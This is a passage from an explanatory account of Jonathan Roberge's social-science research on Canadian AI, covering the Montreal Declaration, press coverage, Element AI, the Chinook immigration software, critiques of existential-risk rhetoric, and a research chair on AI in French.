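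One of their three cases is Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 appearance before the US Congress, where he presented machine learning as the solution to many of the problems Facebook might encounter. In Callon's terms, legislators who wanted fewer abuses on the platform now had an interest in the success of its engineers, and the legislators' criticism became a reason to build more of the technology.

Roberge and his co-authors also study how people renegotiate the norms of warfare with the gradual introduction of "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. This slow change has no obvious single translator, so it probably fits Callon's model less well than Zuckerberg's testimony does. These weapons also figured in the public argument for AI ethics in Montreal. In Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, an AI researcher names killer robots and job losses as concerns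 from the beginning.

### The Montreal Declaration

The remaining case is the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of ten ethical principles that includes well-being, privacy, equity and democratic participation. The Université de Montréal initiated it, and a working group from several universities and disciplines prepared it. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and head of the Montreal research institute Mila.

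Roberge and his co-authors see the Declaration as a prime example of how interested parties set the terms of the debate on ethical AI while avoiding substantive commitment. *Deep Learning's Governmentality* sets out the criticism in more detail. In it, Roberge and his colleagues complain that each principle is more general and abstract than the last, and some seem to them naive or at odds with how the industry works. Principle 6.2, for instance, requires AI development to "help eliminate relationships of domination" based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge.

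For their fieldwork between 2016 and 2018, they interviewed 12 machine-learning specialists and four science journalists, and collected more than 400 articles from the local press. One scientist called the industry's much-praised openness "just fake" because companies "share the algorithm but not the data". A computer scientist working in health care compared the concentration of public money on deep learning to betting on a single number at roulette. Of the C$100 million that Quebec initially gave its AI cluster, 80% went to Mila. The differences in wealth and knowledge that the principle condemns were growing, with public support, in the city where it was written.

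Roberge and his co-authors' larger charge is that the Declaration helps the industry regulate itself. Quebec's government endorsed it as part of a strategy that also included the cluster, an observatory on the effects of AI and a district of AI companies. They argue that this strategy makes everyone a partner and leaves nobody independent enough to check the others. They borrow the phrase "an escape from regulation" from the scholar Ben Wagner. But they write that being critical means asking how the box is made, "not to put it on fire", and they do not treat the Declaration as a cover for some hidden truth. Roberge had learned a similar caution from Ricoeur's account of ideology.

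No direct reply from the Declaration's supporters has been found, but the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac defended it before a committee of Canada's House of Commons, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He described more than 20 public events over eight months, in Quebec and in Europe, where over 500 people discussed scenarios of the near future. The results included 60 subprinciples and 35 recommendations for public policy. Dilhac acknowledged that the Declaration was not binding but said its purpose was to guide standards, regulation and legislation. He also said that companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles, or the laws that parliaments should draft.

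This testimony weakens the charge of escaping regulation, at least as it applies to Dilhac's own aims. It also partly answers the complaint about abstraction, because Dilhac explained that privacy might count for less in medicine if using the data improved patients' health and each patient consented. But the principles have no fixed order of priority, so someone still has to decide which takes priority in harder cases, and the Declaration gives nobody the authority to do so.

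The concept of translation cannot settle the dispute over the Declaration. The consultation looks like enlistment in Callon's sense, since 500 people supported a project that a university group had defined, but a campaign for strict AI laws would have to enlist people in the same way. The criticism depends instead on the Declaration's lack of binding commitments. Dilhac likened it to the Helsinki declaration on medical research, which is also not binding but gained force when ethics committees, journals and lawmakers adopted its rules. He told the committee that the work of turning Montreal's principles into industrial standards was still to be done.

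## Studies of Canadian AI and the chair on AI in French, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020, INRS announced "Shaping 21st Century AI", an international project to compare public debates about AI in Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Eight researchers at five institutions shared more than C$2.4 million, including nearly C$370,000 from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, according to Laberge (2020). The project ran from 2021 to 2024. The researchers wanted to know who says what about AI, where, how, and with how much power. They planned to analyse, among other sources, Twitter conversations from 2012 to 2021.

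Roberge led the Canadian team. His co-investigator was Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University, who studies communications policy. Castelle was co-investigator on the British team at Warwick, led by the sociologist Noortje Marres. The four teams studied the media, public policy, scientific research and public engagement in turn, so that they could compare countries as well as these areas within each country.

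The project's subtitle begins "Controversies and Closure". STS scholars study controversies because people argue openly about a technology before they come to take it for granted. Closure is the end of the argument, whether or not anyone has settled it. The teams assumed that AI had produced many disputes and that something tended to close them. The Canadian researchers first searched newspapers for what that was.

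### Canadian news coverage before ChatGPT

*Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, analysed 7,244 articles on AI published between 2012 and 2021 in the French-language *La Presse* and *Le Devoir* and the English-language *Globe and Mail*, *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's* magazine. Roberge and McKelvey directed the study, and Guillaume Dandurand was a postdoctoral researcher at INRS. The team used one program to pick out the names of people and organizations, and another to identify the main themes by finding words that often occur together. They also interviewed 14 journalists about how newsrooms choose their stories.

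The largest share of the articles, 2,526 or just over a third, dealt with business, the economy or the financing of AI, and 2,010 dealt with possible uses in fields such as health care and transport. Nearly 45% of the French-language coverage appeared in the business pages; the English data did not record the section. One journalist estimated that the press presents new technologies in a "wow" manner 90% of the time. Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer in Toronto, appeared more often in the English coverage and Bengio more often in the French, but the coverage otherwise differed little between the two languages.

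AI researchers were the most prominent experts. No critical scholar of AI had more than 40 appearances in the period. The federal government had put more than C$1.5 billion into AI, yet the papers paid little attention to this money or to the shared interests of the universities, companies and governments involved. None of the 14 journalists raised these ties as a democratic problem. Newsrooms were also using AI more and more, but they rarely discussed what it meant for journalism.

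The tone changed somewhat over the decade. Until 2016, reporters mostly explained briefly what AI was, which tended to inflate expectations. Coverage peaked between 2017 and 2020 and began to include disputes, such as those over Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that wanted to build a district full of sensors in Toronto, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that violated Canadian privacy law. Coverage then levelled off, and ethics became the usual language of criticism. Dandurand and colleagues distrust this language because, as Roberge had argued in his work on the Montreal Declaration, it suits organizations that prefer voluntary principles to law.

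*Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an article based on the same research, names this pattern. Its title refers to processes of translation, in Callon's sense, that "cool down debates over the merits of technology". Scholars of controversy usually study hot disputes, but this article tries to explain a cold one. A debate can cool without anyone suppressing a story. For example, a business reporter short of time may call a famous scientist, visit a start-up and quote a minister on jobs. All of them benefit from the coverage without anyone asking whether the public money was well spent.

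The counts are good evidence that the press treated AI as a business subject. They are weaker evidence of freezing, which implies that a dispute was active and then died down. Dandurand and colleagues note that the Clearview scandal only briefly interrupted the praise. But most scandals leave the news quickly, and since the collection contains only articles about AI, it cannot show whether editors dropped these disputes sooner than disputes on other subjects.

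The team made five recommendations to newsrooms:

1. Invest in technology journalism instead of leaving AI to the business desk.
2. Stop treating AI as a prophecy, and separate what it does now from what somebody expects it to do.
3. Follow the money, including the sums that publicly funded organizations hand out with little scrutiny.
4. Quote a wider range of experts.
5. Have journalists work with data teams and with specialists in both computing and social science.

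The team planned to address the fourth by building a database of Canadian social scientists who work on AI. The others mostly require time and staff, and the same report describes the Canadian press as being in financial crisis.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

These articles all predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they cannot show how Canadian newspapers treat AI now. The pattern also varied between countries before then. In France, an open letter about autonomous weapons brought the risks of AI into the national press in 2015, although companies and the state still dominated coverage in the following years.

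Roberge returned to the subject in a special issue of the *Journal of Digital Social Research* on generative AI, which produces text and images. He edited the issue with McKelvey, Joanna Redden and Luke Stark. Their introduction, *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), describes two changes in how the press deals with AI. First, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments framed months of coverage and brought talk of catastrophe into the news. Second, *The New York Times* and most major Canadian news outlets sued OpenAI, so the press, which had said little about AI's effects on journalism, became a party to a dispute over them.

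The editors do not regard this as the open debate that was missing before. They sort public talk about AI into hype, scandal, inevitability and silence, and count much of the alarm as "criti-hype", historian of technology Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims and turns them into threats. McKelvey and colleagues also argue that companies now reach the public directly, through demonstrations. Millions can try a new model on the day of its release but have no say in what the company builds next.

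The theory risks being circular. If quiet coverage shows that someone has closed a debate, and alarmed coverage shows that hype has taken a new form, hardly any coverage could count against the theory. The editors do propose testing whether criticism informs and empowers the public or mainly draws attention to the speaker. That test would require reading each article, because well-founded and vague warnings look the same in a count of themes.

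One contributor, Kate Miltner, did a similar analysis of Lensa, an app that made profile pictures with a biased image model. She found that journalists reported the harms but presented them as "just the way things are". This suggests that a subject can get a lot of news coverage without becoming a matter of political choice. Her finding extends the idea of freezing out in a way other researchers can check.

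### Element AI and the researchers

The sale of Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio co-founded in 2016, was one of the disputes of the peak years. In *Sciences et dissonances*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues retrace the company's finances. It raised C$137.5 million in June 2017 from investors including Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Tencent, and another C$200 million in the autumn of 2019 from backers including Quebec's government and its public pension fund manager. Observers had valued it at C$1 billion, but it never managed to develop a product and find a market. In November 2020, the American company ServiceNow bought it for C$230 million, over C$100 million less than it had raised in those two rounds.

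Roberge, Dandurand, Morin and Senneville examined the case of Element AI in a 2022 article in the journal *Réseaux*. Its title asks whether narwhals and unicorns hide to die. A "unicorn" is a start-up worth a billion dollars, and Canadians sometimes call their own "narwhals". The subtitle, as listed in the INRS catalogue, gives the themes as cybernetics and governance. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues cite the article's observation that the media had presented Element AI as a kind of national project that "could" make Quebec a world leader in AI. Such promises help to attract investors, whose money then makes the promises more believable. Element AI sustained this cycle for about four years with few customers.

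*Sciences et dissonances* was the Canadian team's third report, after those on the media and on public policy. For this one, the team turned to researchers, from computer scientists to social scientists. It invited 89 specialists and interviewed the 19 who accepted. The interviews took place by video in the summer of 2023 and lasted one to three hours each. About 63% of the interviewees worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 47% were in Quebec.

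The main finding is a wide gap between how governments and the media promote Canadian AI and the conditions in which researchers work. Large models need money, data and computing power that Canadian laboratories struggle to get, while American companies lead their development. The interviewees disagreed about what "AI" means and whether language models understand anything. Some attributed the models' success to their growing size, but several thought this growth would harm the field in the long run. Disinformation was one of the few dangers that seemed to worry nearly everyone.

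Roberge and his colleagues found a continuum of views among computer scientists and social scientists, where they had expected a sharper divide. People in both groups criticized the ties between university departments and the AI industry. Many also doubted the "existential risks" then in the news and wanted action on harms that researchers had already documented.

The selection of interviewees may explain part of this agreement. Surprisingly few people from Mila or from the Vector Institute, its counterpart in Toronto, replied to the invitation. The team suspects that those who took part already had complaints, and that people who benefit from the present funding had less reason to talk. In a footnote, the team defends the sample as fairly close to the population of Canadian AI experts, but the comparison covers traits such as discipline and region, so dissatisfied people could still be overrepresented.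 The interviews show that such criticism exists inside the field, but they can't establish how common it is.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Roberge has signed several texts with others on AI regulation, AI safety and catastrophic risk. No statement that he made alone on these subjects has been found.

The team's second report, *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams* (2024), covers federal policy in four case studies, including government purchases of AI and consultations on facial recognition. As Chartier-Edwards and colleagues summarize it, the government intervened mainly to help industry adopt AI, and coordinated its own use of it poorly. They considered the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act more likely to accommodate the industry than to give the public a new role.

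In *AI statecraft heating‑up*, Chartier-Edwards, Blottiere and Roberge studied a failure of oversight involving software called Chinook. In 2020 and 2021, lawyers and journalists noticed an unusual number of refusals among French-speaking Africans applying to come to Quebec, often for standardized and sometimes nonsensical reasons. A lawsuit revealed that the federal immigration department had been using Chinook since 2018. They explain that Chinook displays applications in an Excel spreadsheet so that officers can process them in groups. It also shows risk indicators drawn from past cases and offers a menu of reasons for refusal.

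The department said that Chinook contained no AI and no algorithm that made decisions. The immigration lawyer Wei William Tao replied that it reversed the order of the work, so that officers would "decide first, justify later". He and another lawyer told a parliamentary committee that the department described Chinook this way to avoid oversight. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues accept that Chinook was not strictly AI, but consider it significant that neither the politicians nor the witnesses could say how close it came. An earlier report had already documented racism in the department, so the case does not prove that the software caused the refusals. It does show that an agency can escape a rule that applies only to "AI" by describing its software as something else.

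Chinook is also a better example of freezing out than most of those in the news study. Reporters treated it as a detail in other stories, such as racism in the department or the quarrel between Ottawa and Quebec, and the questions about the software faded without being answered.

*Recursive Power*, a 2023 handbook chapter to which McKelvey and Roberge contributed equally, is the most direct text on catastrophic risk. It compares two visions of AI from 2014. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential risk" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, expected cheap, reliable intelligence that would run almost unnoticed behind everything. He gave the example of IBM's Watson, a program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. McKelvey and Roberge see the two visions as points on one continuum. Each combines a doctrine (a story about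 where humanity is going) with what Foucault called a "dispositif" (the practical arrangements through which power works, such as funding and regulation).

McKelvey and Roberge connect Musk's vision with superintelligence and longtermism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Longtermism gives great weight to the people who may live in the far future. McKelvey and Roberge take an example of longtermist arithmetic from the critic Émile P. Torres. If 10²³ people could one day exist, helping 0.00000000001% of them would mean helping 10 billion people, ten times the billion whom the same effort might lift out of extreme poverty today.

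On this reasoning, present problems, even climate change, come second. McKelvey and Roberge argue that the result is "a striking depoliticization of AI", in which a small elite decides what the problem is and the only revolution anyone imagines is technological. They call this power recursive because fear of a dangerous AI leads people like Musk to fund AI companies, as he funded OpenAI, and the progress of those companies makes the fear more urgent.

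This argument concerns the warnings' effects and leaves open whether they are true. A warning may attract money, flatter the person who gives it and still be correct. McKelvey and Roberge also call regulation aimed at superintelligence mostly speculative, a criticism that becomes weaker as AI systems become more capable. They associate the doctrine with an industry that regulates itself and resists the state, but this does not fit the 2023 pause letter very well. Its signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves.

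Their figures for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that longtermism has influenced, are also less dramatic than their argument. Funders associated with the movement spent $416 million in 2019. About a tenth of that, $40 million, went to risks from AI, compared with $2 million for a category that included near-term climate change and mental health.

In *If (world2vec) Then vec2politics*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Roberge (2024) apply the idea of recursive power to Bengio, partly because he had begun to write about AI regulation. They treat him as a spokesman, in Callon's sense, and compare his political ideas with the techniques of his field, such as backpropagation, which uses a network's errors to adjust the calculations that produced them. They argue that his vision of society and the way the machines work reinforce each other. Bengio was in a position to spread this vision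 because, according to Chartier-Edwards and colleagues, he advised ServiceNow and co-chaired the federal government's advisory council on AI.

### The chair on AI in French

In June 2024, the Quebec government and its research fund for society and culture awarded Roberge and Destiny Tchehouali their joint chair, with C$1.88 million over five years. Tchehouali, an expert in discoverability and digital governance, has worked on both subjects for UNESCO and the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, the association of French-speaking countries. Madoyan reports that the chair's program has three themes and gives priority to digital literacy and to algorithmic biases against French-language culture. Nearly ten researchers from four universities and some 40 collaborators take part. One of the partners is the Sciences Po médialab in Paris, which led the French part of Shaping AI.

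Roberge had studied cultural intermediation since the beginning of his Canada Research Chair, and in the new chair he applies that work to French. Discoverability is the likelihood that people will come across a piece of online content without looking for it. For example, someone who lets a music service choose songs may never hear a Quebec singer they could have found by searching for the name. Roberge told Madoyan that the predominance of English in AI and platforms is "quite directly detrimental" to the visibility of French content. A system that learns from mostly English material can favour English in its results. People then choose more of the English content they are shown, and the system can learn from those choices in turn.

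Roberge's own project was subject to this pressure. Because the four national teams worked together, the Canadians wrote their report on the news in English first. They then translated it into French with DeepL, a program that runs on neural networks, and corrected the result.

INRS's *A Promising First Cultural Forum on AI in the Francophonie* (2025) says the chair's research shows that platforms increasingly marginalize French-language material and that automated recommendations underrepresent it, but gives no figures. A small share of French songs among the recommendations could reflect a small catalogue or the listeners' own tastes. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers would have to compare its recommendations with what is available and with what the same people choose for themselves.

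The forum, called Cultur'IA, brought together nearly 80 people in May 2025, ahead of a conference of French-speaking culture ministers. Its three panels covered discoverability, AI systems that reflect the variety of the French-speaking world, and copyright in generative AI. Roberge said there that AI "is not merely a technological issue" and called for a French-speaking dialogue about AI that serves "diversity and cultural sovereignty". No later dated public statement by him was found.

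The chair's page at INRS goes further, describing the ability to develop AI that reflects a distinct culture as a question of sovereignty. This is in tension with the earlier studies, in which Roberge and his colleagues criticized governments and newspapers for treating AI as a national resource. The two positions are compatible if the chair aims to give French speakers a say in systems they already use, but less so if it aims to make Quebec a "major player" in AI, as Madoyan puts it in announcing the chair.
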